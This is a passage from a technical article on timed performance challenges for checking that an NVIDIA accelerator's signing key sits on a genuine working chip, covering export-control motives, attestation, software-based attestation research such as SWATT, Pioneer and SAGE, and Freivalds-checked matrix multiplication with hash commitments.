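# Timed performance challenges for proving that a device key sits on a full working AI accelerator

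## What a signature from an AI chip proves, and what it leaves open

An AI accelerator is a chip built for machine-learning arithmetic, most often a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), together with the fast memory in the same package. Recent accelerators from NVIDIA, the leading maker, carry a secret signing key that the company writes into the silicon at manufacture. A remote person or agency, called the verifier, can send such a chip a message, receive it back signed, and conclude that one particular chip's key produced the signature. The party that answers and claims to hold the chip is called the prover.

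Producing a signature takes very little computing, though, so any cheap processor that had the key could do it. To check whether the key is on a working accelerator, a verifier needs a harder test. One proposal is a timed performance challenge, a fresh, unpredictable task that the prover must answer correctly within a time limit that only capable hardware should meet. It is an open question whether such challenges can tell a genuine chip from a device that merely holds its key.

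### Why governments want to check on chips from afar

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced accelerators to China since 2022, but smugglers continue to evade the rules. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Her interviewee, Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is cautious about such numbers because the models behind them start from detected smuggling. Diversion is easy because factories outside the US make most of these chips, and a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user.

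In October 2026 Feldgoise and two colleagues published a comparison of ways to check where an exported chip is. They looked at physical inspection, inspection by mail or video, inventory software, and several kinds of geolocation, and required each method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspection and ping-based location verification, which times signals between the chip and trusted servers, met all four requirements. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never caught more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. Feldgoise told Tavenner that pings nonetheless have serious limitations.

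Congress is close to making some check of this kind compulsory. Maggie Eastland reported that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December 2026 to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill, the last consent the measure needed from congressional leaders. Her sources were anonymous, negotiators had not yet released the text, and the package still had to pass, though Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. By her account, the Act directs the Commerce Department to require that advanced chips sent abroad have a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism that can prevent diversion. Allowing either mechanism could matter, because CSET's researchers count inventory tools among the methods that fall short on security.

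In December 2025 NVIDIA described its fleet-monitoring software as optional and customer-installed, and said that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking or kill switches. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require non-US "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in renting out accelerators, to use the same service, now called Fleet Intelligence. The stated purpose is to let customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. The service covers more than 100,000 GPUs. NVIDIA gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that it has also disclosed no enforcement procedures or penalties.

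In-person inspection is not a complete answer either. GZERO Media reports that the US Justice Department charged employees of Super Micro, an American server maker, with unlawfully sending China $510 million of servers built around NVIDIA chips, through Taiwan and Southeast Asia. The smugglers allegedly used "dummy servers" to fool American inspectors and a hairdryer to remove labels and serial numbers. If the allegation is true, it mainly supports cryptographic checks in general, because a signature request would have exposed a box with no genuine chip in it, and removing labels doesn't change a key fused into silicon. It supports performance challenges less directly, by suggesting that smugglers will go to the trouble of building a fake when they know what inspectors will check. If inspectors check only signatures, smugglers could respond by building fakes that pass that check.

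### How a chip signs for itself

Attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity and state, which someone at a distance can check. NVIDIA has published little about how its version works inside the chip, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced it together from patents, a white paper and the traffic they intercepted between NVIDIA's software and an H100 GPU. With the standard parts of any such scheme filled in, the sequence runs roughly like this:

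1. During manufacture NVIDIA burns a device key into fuses on the chip. The key is unique to that chip, nobody can change it afterwards, and only the chip's security processor can read it.
2. NVIDIA issues a certificate, a signed statement that the public counterpart of this key belongs to a genuine chip. Certificates form a chain. The company's root key vouches for an intermediate key, which vouches for the next, down to the individual device, so a verifier has to trust only the root.
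3. When the chip starts up, it checks NVIDIA's signatures on its own firmware before running it. The security processor signs reports with an attestation key, which it derives from the identities embedded in the silicon.
4. The verifier sends a nonce, a random value that it uses only once. Without the nonce a prover could record one good answer and replay it for years.
5. The security processor collects a set of measurements of the chip's state and signs them together with the nonce.
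6. The verifier checks the signature, follows the certificates up to the root, confirms that the nonce is its own, and compares the measurements with reference values from the manufacturer.

It is not entirely settled which processor does the signing. A company talk described one microcontroller on the chip as the signer, and the patents describe another. Gu and colleagues note that the difference doesn't affect security, since both sit inside the trusted boundary. What matters for decoys is that both are small control processors, and that the parts of the chip that do AI work have no role in the signature.

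In attestation, a "measurement" is a record, usually a cryptographic digest, of what firmware is loaded and how the chip is configured. According to NVIDIA's documentation, its verifier software compares these runtime values with "golden" values in a reference manifest. A match shows that the chip is in the intended state, but the comparison does not test how fast the chip multiplies or how much of its memory still works.

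Fleet Intelligence offers this procedure as a service. According to NVIDIA's developer blog, a software agent on the customer's server obtains the signed evidence from the GPU and sends it to NVIDIA's attestation service, which returns a pass or a fail, daily or on demand. Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. It monitors the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, without attestation. Gu and colleagues extracted attestation reports from an H100, so the limit seems to come from the service rather than the chip.

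The agent also collects performance figures, such as utilisation and memory bandwidth. How far a verifier can rely on them depends on where they are signed. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), a Vietnamese summary of a report in The Register, describes the power, temperature and network-delay readings as all signed with the certificate in the hardware. In NVIDIA's own account, only the integrity evidence is signed. If NVIDIA's account is accurate, the performance figures come from software on a machine that the operator controls, and a dishonest operator could in principle edit them.

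### Distance from delay

A signed reply to a fresh nonce can also bound the signer's position. A landmark server, which stands at a place the verifier knows, sends the nonce and starts a clock, then stops the clock when the signed reply arrives. If the round trip took time $T$ and signals travel at speed $v$, the signer is at most

$$d = \frac{vT}{2}$$

away. Light covers about 200,000 kilometres a second in glass fibre, so each millisecond of round trip allows 100 kilometres. A cautious verifier would use the speed of light in a vacuum, which allows 150, because a radio link can beat fibre.

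Suppose an operator declares that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark there receives an answer in 3 milliseconds. The signer must be within 300 kilometres, or 450 by the more cautious estimate. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres away, so an answer from there would take at least about 17 milliseconds by any route. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), uses a similar Malaysian example in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, and describes the result as a way to "rule out that the chip is further away".

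The method can only overestimate the chip's distance, because congestion, detours and signing time all lengthen the round trip. Five extra milliseconds add 500 kilometres to the bound. An operator can add delay but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. The scheme is therefore better suited to export control than to finding a chip. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* distinguishes locating a chip anywhere on Earth from the narrower problem of showing that it is not in a restricted country, and argues that the narrower problem is worth solving as soon as possible. Satellite positioning is far more precise, to within metres in good conditions, but a cheat can forge its signals with about $200 of equipment.

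A private fibre line is the one real way to make a chip look closer than it is. To get useful precision, practical systems convert delay into distance using the speeds of ordinary internet traffic, which are well below the speed of light. A private line avoids the usual congestion and routing, so a distant chip's answer arrives sooner than it would at those speeds. IAPS puts the precision of delay-based methods at 10 to 1,000 kilometres, depending on the algorithm and the circumstances, and Voltgrid News cites CSET for a best case of about 20 miles.

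The cost estimates are all modest but inconsistent. IAPS expected a software-only scheme to cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer reports an IAPS figure of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. A demonstration with H100 chips used Google's cloud servers as landmarks, which would save much of that cost.

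The response time limits how far away the signer can be. A decoy with no key of its own could forward the nonce to the smuggled chip and return that chip's signature, but the added delay would reveal the forwarding. But if the key itself stays at the declared location, the check passes even if the computing power is elsewhere. NVIDIA's service may have a further gap. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling*, relaying Reuters, describes the service as timing communication between customer systems and NVIDIA's servers, which leaves open whether the GPU signs during the timed exchange. If it does not, the delay locates the host computer rather than the GPU.

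### Three claims that sound alike

"This chip is genuine and it is in Malaysia" bundles together several things that a verifier may or may not have established.

- The key claim: whoever answered was able to use the device key.
- The capacity claim: whoever answered commands the computing power and memory bandwidth of an accelerator of the declared model.
- The binding claim: the key and the capacity belong to one chip, and that chip is in one place, the declared one.

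A valid signature over a fresh nonce is about as strong as cryptographic evidence gets for the claim about the key, and timing the signature limits how far away the key can be. The other two claims rest on the assumptions that the key cannot leave its chip and that the chip works. These assumptions surely hold for nearly all chips in nearly all data centres, but enforcement is concerned with the exceptions, which their owners have chosen and prepared.

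A performance challenge directly tests the capacity claim, but unless the designer adds something, it does not test the binding claim, because the GPU sits in a server whose operating system and drivers the operator runs. NVIDIA's security model, as Gu and colleagues describe it, assumes an adversary who may control the host's software, tamper with traffic between the processor and the GPU, and detach and reattach GPUs at will. Such an operator can send the nonce to one device and the computing task to another. The verifier then receives a valid signature and a correct, on-time result, with no evidence that one chip produced both.

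An export-control agency might not need the binding claim if a verifier could establish that the computing capacity of all the declared chips was at the right place at the same time. A smuggler who has to keep an equally capable accelerator running at the declared site for every one he diverts gains little by the diversion. The binding claim becomes necessary when the challenges arrive one at a time, because one genuine accelerator might then serve several keys in turn, or when the identity of the particular chip is in dispute.

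### Four kinds of impostor

An impostor is any set of hardware, at one site or several, that answers in place of the genuine accelerator. The decoy is the device at the declared site that can answer with the genuine key. Impostors differ in what other hardware helps the decoy answer.

| Impostor | At the declared place | Claims that are true |
|---|---|---|
| Key without its accelerator | A small device that can use the key | Key |
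| Defective or stripped chip | The original chip, still able to sign, with its computing units or memory broken or missing | Key |
| Key backed by a nearby accelerator | The decoy, with a different accelerator in the same rack, building or city | Key and capacity |
| Key backed by a distant accelerator | The decoy only; the accelerator that does the work is far away | Key and capacity, but the capacity is elsewhere |

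The smuggling concern is about a key held apart from its accelerator, because the accelerator can keep computing for its new owner without signing anything. Physical attacks may extract keys from chips, and Gu and colleagues note that sophisticated physical attacks are outside the scope of NVIDIA's protection. They consider such attacks difficult and likely to ruin the chip, so a supply of extracted keys would be expensive.

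GPUs fail in service, and because a separate microcontroller does the signing, one with dead computing units might keep producing valid signatures without any attack. NVIDIA's public documentation does not make clear whether a GPU with, say, failed memory would start up far enough to sign. A broken chip would be of limited use to a smuggler if regulators keep a registry of keys. Every working chip has its own key, so regulators could see that the diverted chip's key had stopped signing, whatever the broken chip signs. A broken chip would be more useful for deceiving someone who estimates computing power by counting keys, such as a party to an agreement on how much of it each side may hold.

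A nearby accelerator is difficult to catch by timing the network. CSET's reported best-case uncertainty of 20 miles (about 32 kilometres) corresponds to roughly a third of a millisecond of round-trip time, and every device in a large city falls within it. One remedy would be to recognise the individual chip by its behaviour, or fingerprint. Using a distant accelerator requires a relay to forward the challenge and return the answer, which adds travel time. Whether that delay is noticeable depends on how long the task takes. A delay of 40 milliseconds is obvious if the task takes five milliseconds, but not if it takes ten seconds and has a loose deadline.

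### The hardware that a challenge can test

Two features make an accelerator hard to imitate with cheaper equipment. One is its matrix units, which NVIDIA calls tensor cores. These circuits multiply whole blocks of numbers in one operation, while an ordinary processor core handles far fewer numbers at a time. Together, an H100's matrix units can perform close to a thousand trillion 16-bit operations a second. Other processors have matrix units too, but few have nearly as many.

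The other is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips in the same package as the processor. The H100s that Gu and colleagues tested have 80 gigabytes each, which the processor can read at a little over 3 terabytes a second. Connections outside the package are much slower. Links between H100s in the same server carry up to 900 gigabytes a second, counting both directions. The PCIe connection to the host computer and its larger memory carries about 64 gigabytes a second each way, and a fast data-centre network port perhaps 50. An H100 could read its entire memory in about 25 milliseconds, but moving the same 80 gigabytes in over PCIe would take more than a second, and over the network port longer still.

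These ratios help a verifier only if the task forces the impostor to send a lot of data over the slow links. A nonce is a few dozen bytes, and a short answer may be no longer, so either crosses any of these connections almost instantly. If a challenge fits in a small message and the receiving hardware expands it into a large computation in its own memory, the challenge tests whether an accelerator exists somewhere, but the bandwidth between that accelerator and the decoy hardly affects the result.

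## Timed challenges and their origin in self-checking code

A timed challenge begins like attestation, with a nonce, but the prover has to put the nonce through a computation instead of merely signing it. Let $n$ be the nonce and $f$ a function that both sides know. The verifier sends $n$ at time $t_1$, receives an answer $y$ at time $t_2$, and accepts if

$$y = f(n) \quad \text{and} \quad t_2 - t_1 \le T,$$

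where $T$ is the time limit. The verifier also needs some way of knowing $f(n)$. In the simplest designs it computes the function itself, which may take much longer than $T$, because the deadline applies only to the prover. It can even do so beforehand, since it chooses the nonce.

An accepted answer is evidence of fast hardware only under four assumptions. One is that the prover could not have prepared the answer. The nonce must be unpredictable and come from a range too large to tabulate, and $f$ must use it from the first step, because otherwise the prover could store the part of the work that all nonces share. How large the range must be depends on how much the opponent can store. In *New Results for Timing-Based Attestation*, Kovah, Kallenberg and colleagues describe a timed check they designed for office PCs at MITRE, an American research organisation. They settled for a 32-bit nonce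 because a table of every possible answer would take 96 gigabytes, which they thought a server could store but a typical PC could not. Two H100s could hold that table in memory, so a challenge for accelerators needs a longer nonce, which adds almost no work.

There must also be no faster way to compute $f$ than the one the verifier timed. Suppose $f$ takes a number, shifts its binary digits to the left, adds the result to the original number, and repeats this a thousand times. Each step multiplies the number by a constant, so a prover can replace all thousand steps with a single multiplication and answer almost at once.

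The verifier must also know how long the declared chip takes, at what clock speed, and what faster chips an impostor might own, because a newer accelerator could answer for an older one within the time limit. Finally, the method assumes that the prover has no outside help, such as a second machine that could solve the problem for it.

### Benchmarks that resist cheating

Timed challenges grew partly out of distrust of benchmark results. In *Towards uncheatable benchmarks* (1993), Cai, Lipton and colleagues observed that designers had concentrated on making benchmarks realistic and had left their trustworthiness to third parties. They proposed schemes based on cryptography and complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, so that people could trust the difficulty of certain computational problems instead of individuals and organisations. Jin-Yi Cai, one of the four,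 said in the University at Buffalo's *Complexity Theory May Offer Best Benchmarks For Testing Computers* (1995) that manufacturers know the standard benchmarks in advance, so the results are not always trustworthy, and that the tests need some randomness.

The 1993 schemes relied on cryptographic assumptions. Ar and Cai (1993), in *Uncheatable Benchmarks Using Numerical Instability*, offered what they called the first practical version. It used numerically unstable matrix computations, in which tiny rounding errors grow into large differences, so a mathematically equivalent shortcut would presumably give a visibly different number. They claimed that anyone could check the results, that the computation had a known minimum time, and that it resembled existing benchmarks.

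This work guards against a manufacturer who overstates a machine's speed, a problem close to checking an accelerator's claimed capacity. Security researchers later used nonces and timing to check whether someone had tampered with a machine's software instead.

### SWATT and Pioneer

Suppose malware has altered a few bytes of a device's memory. The verifier asks for a checksum, a short number that depends on every byte, and sends a nonce that determines the order in which the device must read its memory. The malware can still produce the right checksum if it keeps a copy of the original bytes and redirects reads of the altered addresses to that copy. But because the nonce makes the read order unpredictable, the malware has to check every read. Even one extra instruction per read adds a measurable delay over millions of reads.

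In 2004, Arvind Seshadri, Adrian Perrig and two colleagues published SWATT, which applied this approach to embedded devices, the small computers inside other equipment. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022), which later brought the approach to GPUs, reports that SWATT's run time became prohibitive on machines with large memories because it read the entire memory.

*Pioneer* (Seshadri, Luk and colleagues, 2005) adapted the method to a Pentium 4 server processor by having the code check only itself. A trusted machine sends a nonce, and a small verification function on the untrusted computer returns a checksum of its own instructions. If the answer is correct and on time, the trusted machine treats the function as intact. The function then computes a cryptographic digest of the program the user wants to run, and runs it. A monitor built on this design detected every publicly known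 rootkit (malware that hides inside the operating system) for the Linux 2.6 kernel.

The designers put much of their effort into leaving an attacker no spare time. Processors of that period could start several instructions in each clock cycle, so an attacker could run an extra instruction in any empty slot without slowing the code. The designers arranged the code to fill these slots. They used simple operations, such as addition and exclusive or, and made each block of code depend on the result of the previous one, so that nobody could save time by reordering the blocks. They could not prove that their code was the fastest possible, and they called this an open problem.

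Pioneer also required that the verifier know the processor model, clock speed and memory latency, that the owner had not overclocked the chip, and that the untrusted machine could not contact any other computer during the test. Seshadri and colleagues suggested enforcing this isolation by connecting the machine to the verifier with a cable or by configuring the local network.

Kovah and colleagues later relaxed some of these conditions. They ran a similar check on Windows PCs over ten network links, through six switches and three routers, and detected tampering that slowed the computation by only 1.7% on average. They tried to keep each check to around 100 milliseconds so that users would not notice it, which makes a 1.7% slowdown less than two milliseconds. The result is encouraging for timing over a network, but it comes from 31 identical machines inside one organisation. They acknowledged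 that handing the work to another computer remained one of the more effective attacks.

### SAGE brings the method to a GPU

In a paper at a USENIX systems conference in 2023, Ivanov and colleagues from ETH Zürich and the Saudi university KAUST applied the method to the A100, the NVIDIA data-centre GPU that preceded the H100. The group included Perrig, a designer of both SWATT and Pioneer. They wanted to let a customer run sensitive code on a GPU without relying on hardware attestation, even when the customer does not trust the server's operator.

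SAGE's verifier runs on the same server as the GPU, in an Intel SGX enclave, a protected region of the host processor that the operating system cannot read or alter. A distant customer can attest the enclave and then rely on it to time the GPU's responses over a PCIe connection with a delay of about 500 nanoseconds. The threat model is that the operator may control the operating system, intercept PCIe traffic and run other programs on the GPU. However, SAGE also trusts NVIDIA's driver and runtime software, which run outside the enclave. Ivanov and colleagues left the task of moving them inside to future work.

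A check proceeds as follows:

1. The enclave loads the verification function onto the GPU and sends a separate random challenge to each of the chip's 108 multiprocessors, which are blocks of arithmetic units with their own schedulers.
2. Every thread uses the challenge to set its starting values. It then loops, each time reading a piece of the function's own code from a pseudo-random position and mixing the contents and the address into a running checksum.
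3. The GPU adds the threads' checksums together and returns the total.
4. The enclave compares the total with its own calculation and checks the elapsed time.
5. If both are in order, the enclave and the GPU complete the exchange of a fresh secret key. The function then takes a digest of the customer's program, which the enclave checks, and runs the program.

The key exchange also uses the checksum. Only the GPU could have computed it so quickly, so for a moment it is a secret that the GPU uses to authenticate its first message. Ivanov and colleagues checked the exchange with an automated prover, assuming that the checksum does stay secret for that short time.

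### How the checksum fills the chip

The loop has to keep the GPU's integer and multiply-add units busy, or an attacker could use the idle ones. An A100 multiprocessor holds 64 groups of 32 threads and issues instructions from four groups in each clock cycle, so the units stay full even if each group waits 15 cycles for every cycle it works. A read from the GPU's main memory takes 250 to 500 cycles, so the loop fills the wait with a long run of shift-and-add operations, alternating between the chip's two main arithmetic pipelines. Some of these shift to the right, which discards bits, so an attacker can't replace the whole run with one multiplication.

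The checksum also uses up the registers, which are the fastest storage on the chip. It assigns 32 to each thread, which takes all 65,536 in a multiprocessor. An attacker who needs another register has to use shared memory, which has a latency of 30 cycles instead of 4.

NVIDIA documents little of the machine code involved, so the team worked out the instruction format and wrote its own code generator. The generated code ran around 230% faster than the same checksum fully optimised by NVIDIA's assembler. This is a problem for time limits based on ordinary compiled code, because an expert prover would have more than half of the allotted time left over.

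Ivanov and colleagues timed four versions and recorded how long two host machines needed to check the answer:

| Version | Instructions in main loop | GPU time | Share of peak performance | Checking time, AMD / Intel host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain checksum | 428 | 0.494 s | 99% | 21.6 s / 102 s |
| Plain checksum with one added instruction | 429 | 0.498 s | 98% | 21.6 s / 102 s |
| Self-modifying checksum | 8,342 | 0.131 s | 75% | 10 s / 47 s |
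| Self-modifying checksum with an inner loop | 8,342, plus 216 in the inner loop | 12.4 s | 100% | 497 s / 2,337 s |

The first two versions tested whether timing would reveal tampering. The plain loop runs 100,000 times in each of 221,184 threads, for a total of about 9.5 trillion instructions, so adding one instruction to the loop means executing another 22 billion. The team ran the plain version 100 times, found a standard deviation of 0.9 milliseconds, and set the threshold 2.5 standard deviations above the average, at 0.4964 seconds. Honest runs would exceed the threshold about one time in 200, and the verifier would then repeat the test. When the team added an instruction that does nothing, the fastest time they reported was 0.4966 seconds. They concluded that an attacker could not insert even one instruction undetected.

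The conclusion seems too strong for the evidence. The threshold and the fastest tampered time were 0.2 milliseconds apart, on one model of GPU. By count alone, one extra instruction in 428 should add about 1.2 milliseconds, less than the 2.3 milliseconds the threshold allows. The measured slowdown was 3.6 milliseconds, perhaps because the extra instruction disrupted the alternation between the pipelines. An attacker who found a less disruptive place for it might go unnoticed. The test also depends on clock speed, since a GPU running 1% fast would more than make up the lost time.

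A second weakness is that an attacker can have the GPU run an altered copy of the function while computing the checksum over the intact original. The plain version has no full defence against this. The defence is self-modifying code, in which each pass through the loop writes part of the current checksum into one of the function's own instructions, so an attacker has to keep two copies up to date and loses time. But the A100 caches recent instructions, and a program can only force it to reload them by overflowing the cache, so the loop grew to 8,342 instructions. The units then spent much of their time waiting for instructions, and the chip reached only 75% of its peak.

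Adding an inner loop restored full use of the chip, but checking the answer then took more than eight minutes on the faster host, which the team considered impractically long. They did not repeat the added-instruction test on either self-modifying version, and they acknowledge that a large loop makes inserted instructions harder to detect. They think GPU makers could fix the problem with little extra hardware by adding an instruction that clears the cache.

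### Known chip, unknown code

SAGE establishes what code a GPU is running, rather than whether the device is a decoy. It assumes that the verifier already knows the model, core count and clock speed of the server's GPU. Any A100 would give the same checksum for the same challenges, and SAGE deliberately avoids secrets embedded in the hardware because attackers have extracted such secrets before. Each exchange produces a new key, which ties later messages to whatever device answered but does not identify that device.

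Self-checking code tests the software running on known hardware, whereas an export-control verifier wants to know whether an accelerator of the declared model is present and doesn't mind what code it runs. The timing difference is easier to detect in this case. SAGE has to detect a slowdown of less than 1%, but a performance challenge only has to distinguish an accelerator from whatever cheaper hardware a smuggler might substitute. However, SAGE's checksum covers only 524,288 bytes, so it would reveal almost nothing about whether the rest of an accelerator's high-bandwidth memory works.

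It also makes outside help a much bigger problem. When a server has several GPUs, SAGE checks the most powerful first and keeps each one occupied while checking the next. To prevent help from a GPU in another machine, Ivanov and colleagues suggest shortening the checksum until its tolerance is smaller than the network delay. The tolerance in their half-second test was 2.3 milliseconds, much longer than a message takes to cross a data centre and return.

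### The dispute over software-based attestation

The main attack on this line of work came from Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues (2009), in *On the difficulty of software-based attestation of embedded devices*. They described two generic attacks on schemes that rely on tight timing or on leaving no free memory for malware. One uses a return-oriented rootkit, which builds its behaviour from fragments of the device's own legitimate code, so the checksum finds little foreign code. The other compresses the legitimate program to make room for malicious code and restores the original bytes when the checksum needs them. They also described specific attacks on SWATT and on ICE (Indisputable Code Execution), a related family of schemes. They ran all the attacks on commercially available sensors and argued that the schemes would be difficult to repair.

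Kovah and colleagues defended the timing approach against both generic attacks. They dismissed the compression attack because Castelluccia and colleagues had admitted that it changes the timing. They took the return-oriented attack more seriously. Their checksum mixes in the return addresses of the running functions, chosen pseudo-randomly, so an attacker who has altered those addresses must spend time hiding the change. They added this partly in response to the 2009 paper and partly because an outside tester they had asked to break their system had independently found a simpler form of the attack.

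They also conceded that, more generally, an attacker can behave properly while the check runs and misbehave afterwards. Ivanov and colleagues don't discuss the 2009 paper, but SAGE partly solves this problem by placing the customer's program inside the verification function. The program starts as soon as the check ends, leaving no gap for another program to run. After the program finishes, the verifier has to start again.

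In 2012 El Defrawy, Francillon and colleagues, two of whom had written the 2009 paper, said that earlier software-based techniques "lack concrete security guarantees". They proposed small changes to the hardware of cheap devices instead, including protected storage for a key. In *A Security Framework for Analysis and Design of Software Attestation* (2013), Armknecht, Sadeghi and colleagues found that designers of software attestation schemes had discussed their security goals and assumptions only vaguely. The usual cryptographic proofs do not apply to these schemes because they hold no secret. Armknecht and colleagues proposed a formal framework so that designers could state their goals and assumptions explicitly and analyse a scheme against them.

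Much of this dispute concerns hidden code, which matters little when checking for accelerators, because an H100 running a return-oriented rootkit is still a genuine H100. The criticism that still applies is the lack of proof that nobody can compute the answer faster. Ivanov and colleagues argue that their checksum cannot be optimised further because it already runs at the GPU's peak. But running at peak shows only that the hardware is busy, and a better method might reach the same result in fewer steps.

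In 2019, Virgil Gligor and Maverick Woo published a scheme whose checksum evaluates polynomials by a method they proved optimal in both time and memory. According to Ivanov and colleagues, the proof holds only for an idealised machine on which every instruction takes one unit of time, and the computation runs for minutes when the memory is large.

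## Matrix multiplications that are slow to do and quick to check

SAGE's verifier has to repeat the whole checksum to check the answer, and the checksum leaves the chip's matrix units idle. Multiplying two large matrices uses those units, and a verifier can check the product with a tiny fraction of the work needed to compute it.

### Heavy arithmetic on little data

Let $A$ and $B$ be matrices with $N$ rows and $N$ columns. Each of the $N^2$ entries of their product $C$ is a sum of $N$ terms,

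$$C_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{N} A_{ik}B_{kj},$$

so the ordinary method takes $N^3$ multiplications and about as many additions. The inputs contain only $2N^2$ numbers, which means that the chip uses each number $N$ times. The larger the matrices, the more the arithmetic outweighs the memory traffic.

For $N = 32{,}768$, the multiplication needs about $7 \times 10^{13}$ operations, which would take an H100 about 70 milliseconds at its peak 16-bit rate. Each matrix fills about 2 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, so the H100's memory could deliver both inputs and store the product in about two milliseconds. In practice the chip has to fetch some data more than once, but a well-written program still spends nearly all its time in the matrix units.

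People also buy accelerators to do matrix multiplication. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses that attribute over 90% of the floating-point operations in large language models to it. Hardware that answers such a challenge quickly is therefore likely to be the kind that export controls are meant to restrict.

The verifier can send a nonce instead of the matrices, and both sides expand it into the same pseudo-random entries. Random entries prevent a prover from skipping work by exploiting repeated rows or blocks of zeros. But a shortcut that Volker Strassen found in 1969 works for any matrices. It cuts each matrix into quarters and needs seven block multiplications instead of eight. Each application saves at most an eighth of the multiplications and requires extra additions, so a time limit based on the ordinary method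 should allow for a prover who saves perhaps 10 to 20 percent of the time.

### Freivalds' check

In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a fast way to test a claimed product. The verifier picks a random vector $r$ of $N$ entries, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and compares

$$Cr \quad \text{with} \quad A(Br).$$

If $C = AB$, then $A(Br) = Cr$ for every vector $r$. Computing $Br$ first keeps the test fast, because the verifier then only multiplies matrices by vectors and never has to multiply two matrices.

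Now suppose that $C$ is wrong, and let $D = AB - C$. At least one entry of $D$, say $D_{jk}$, is not zero. The test compares $Dr$ with zero, and the $j$-th entry of $Dr$ is

$$(Dr)_j = D_{jk}\,r_k + \sum_{l \neq k} D_{jl}\,r_l.$$

With every entry of $r$ except $r_k$ fixed, the sum on the right is some number $s$, and the whole expression equals $s$ if $r_k = 0$ and $s + D_{jk}$ if $r_k = 1$. These two values differ, so at most one of them is zero, and a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/2. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) uses the same argument as a worked example. The probabilities for independent rounds multiply, so a wrong product passes five rounds with probability at most 1/32, or about 3%.

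A verifier can make each round much more reliable by drawing $r$ from a wider range. If all the arithmetic is modulo a prime $p$ and the entries of $r$ are uniform, the chance of accepting a wrong product falls to at most $1/p$ per round, as *Maverick* (2026) notes for finite fields in general. With a prime near $2^{61}$, a single round is practically certain to catch a wrong product.

Even with 0/1 vectors, the 1/32 worst case hardly matters here, because it applies to a product with, for example, one wrong column. A prover who gets everything else right has saved almost no time. If $D$ has $m$ linearly independent rows, a 0/1 vector misses the error with probability at most $2^{-m}$. A prover who computed nine-tenths of the rows and filled the other 3,277 with random numbers would have essentially no chance of passing even one round. A prover would also save little time by looking for a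 $C$ that is wrong everywhere but leaves $D$ with few independent rows. A few matrix–vector products would turn such a $C$ into the true product, so finding one is nearly as hard as doing the multiplication.

Each round of the check requires three matrix–vector products of about $2N^2$ operations each. For $N = 32{,}768$, one round takes $6.4 \times 10^9$ operations and five rounds take about $3 \times 10^{10}$, which is about 2,200 times fewer than the matrix multiplication takes.

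The check saves less time than its operation count suggests. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) reports tests of a ten-round check that ran on the accelerator itself. On an H100 with matrices of this size, the check took 0.48% as long as the multiplication in 32-bit arithmetic and 2.69% in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI training. The operation count alone would suggest 0.09%. Multiplying a matrix by a few vectors uses each matrix entry only a few times, so memory speed limits how fast the check runs. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) describes the same limit. A check that runs after the multiplication has to read the matrices from high-bandwidth memory again, because they are far too big for the H100's 50-megabyte cache. This is not a serious obstacle for a verifier, whose own work has no deadline.

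### A prover who knows the vector

If the device had to send $C$ to the verifier, the measured time would mostly reflect the speed of the network. With 32-bit entries, $C$ takes up 4.3 gigabytes. Sending it takes about 85 milliseconds over a 50-gigabyte-a-second data-centre port, which is longer than the multiplication itself, and more than half a minute over a one-gigabit-a-second internet connection.

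If the verifier sends $r$ to the prover and asks only for $Cr$, which is 131 kilobytes, the prover can compute $Br$, multiply $A$ by the result, and return the right answer without computing $C$. This is the same shortcut the verifier uses to check the answer, and it takes about 4 billion operations instead of 70 trillion. An ordinary processor could finish in about a second.

Demanding all of $C$ does not help if the prover already knows $r$. He can put $A(Br)$ in one column, at a position where $r$ has a 1, and set the rest of the matrix to zero. This fake satisfies $Cr = A(Br)$ exactly. To pass checks against five known vectors, he needs to fill about five columns.

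Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*, measured a subtler version. Their format for benchmark results publishes the seed of the random vectors so that anyone can recheck the results offline. They altered a correct product by 50% of its overall size, in directions that a test with those vectors could not detect. The altered product passed with a residual (the relative mismatch between the two sides of the test) of 0.000236, well within the allowance for rounding. Comparing copies from several devices also failed to reveal the alteration when all four copies had been altered in the same way.

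### Commit first, then open rows

The repair is to make the prover commit to $C$ before he learns how the verifier will test it. A cryptographic hash allows this without sending the matrix. It condenses any amount of data into, say, 32 bytes, and nobody can feasibly find different data with the same hash. A challenge could run as follows:

1. The verifier sends a nonce and starts the clock.
2. The chip expands the nonce into $A$ and $B$ and computes $C$.
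3. The chip hashes each row of $C$, then hashes the results together in pairs until one value, the root, remains. It returns the root, and the verifier stops the clock.
4. The verifier picks rows at random and asks for them.
5. The prover sends those rows, with the intermediate hashes that connect them to the root.
6. The verifier recomputes the hashes. It then tests each opened row $c_i$ against the corresponding row $a_i$ of $A$ by checking that $c_i r = a_i(Br)$, using a random vector $r$ that it has kept to itself.

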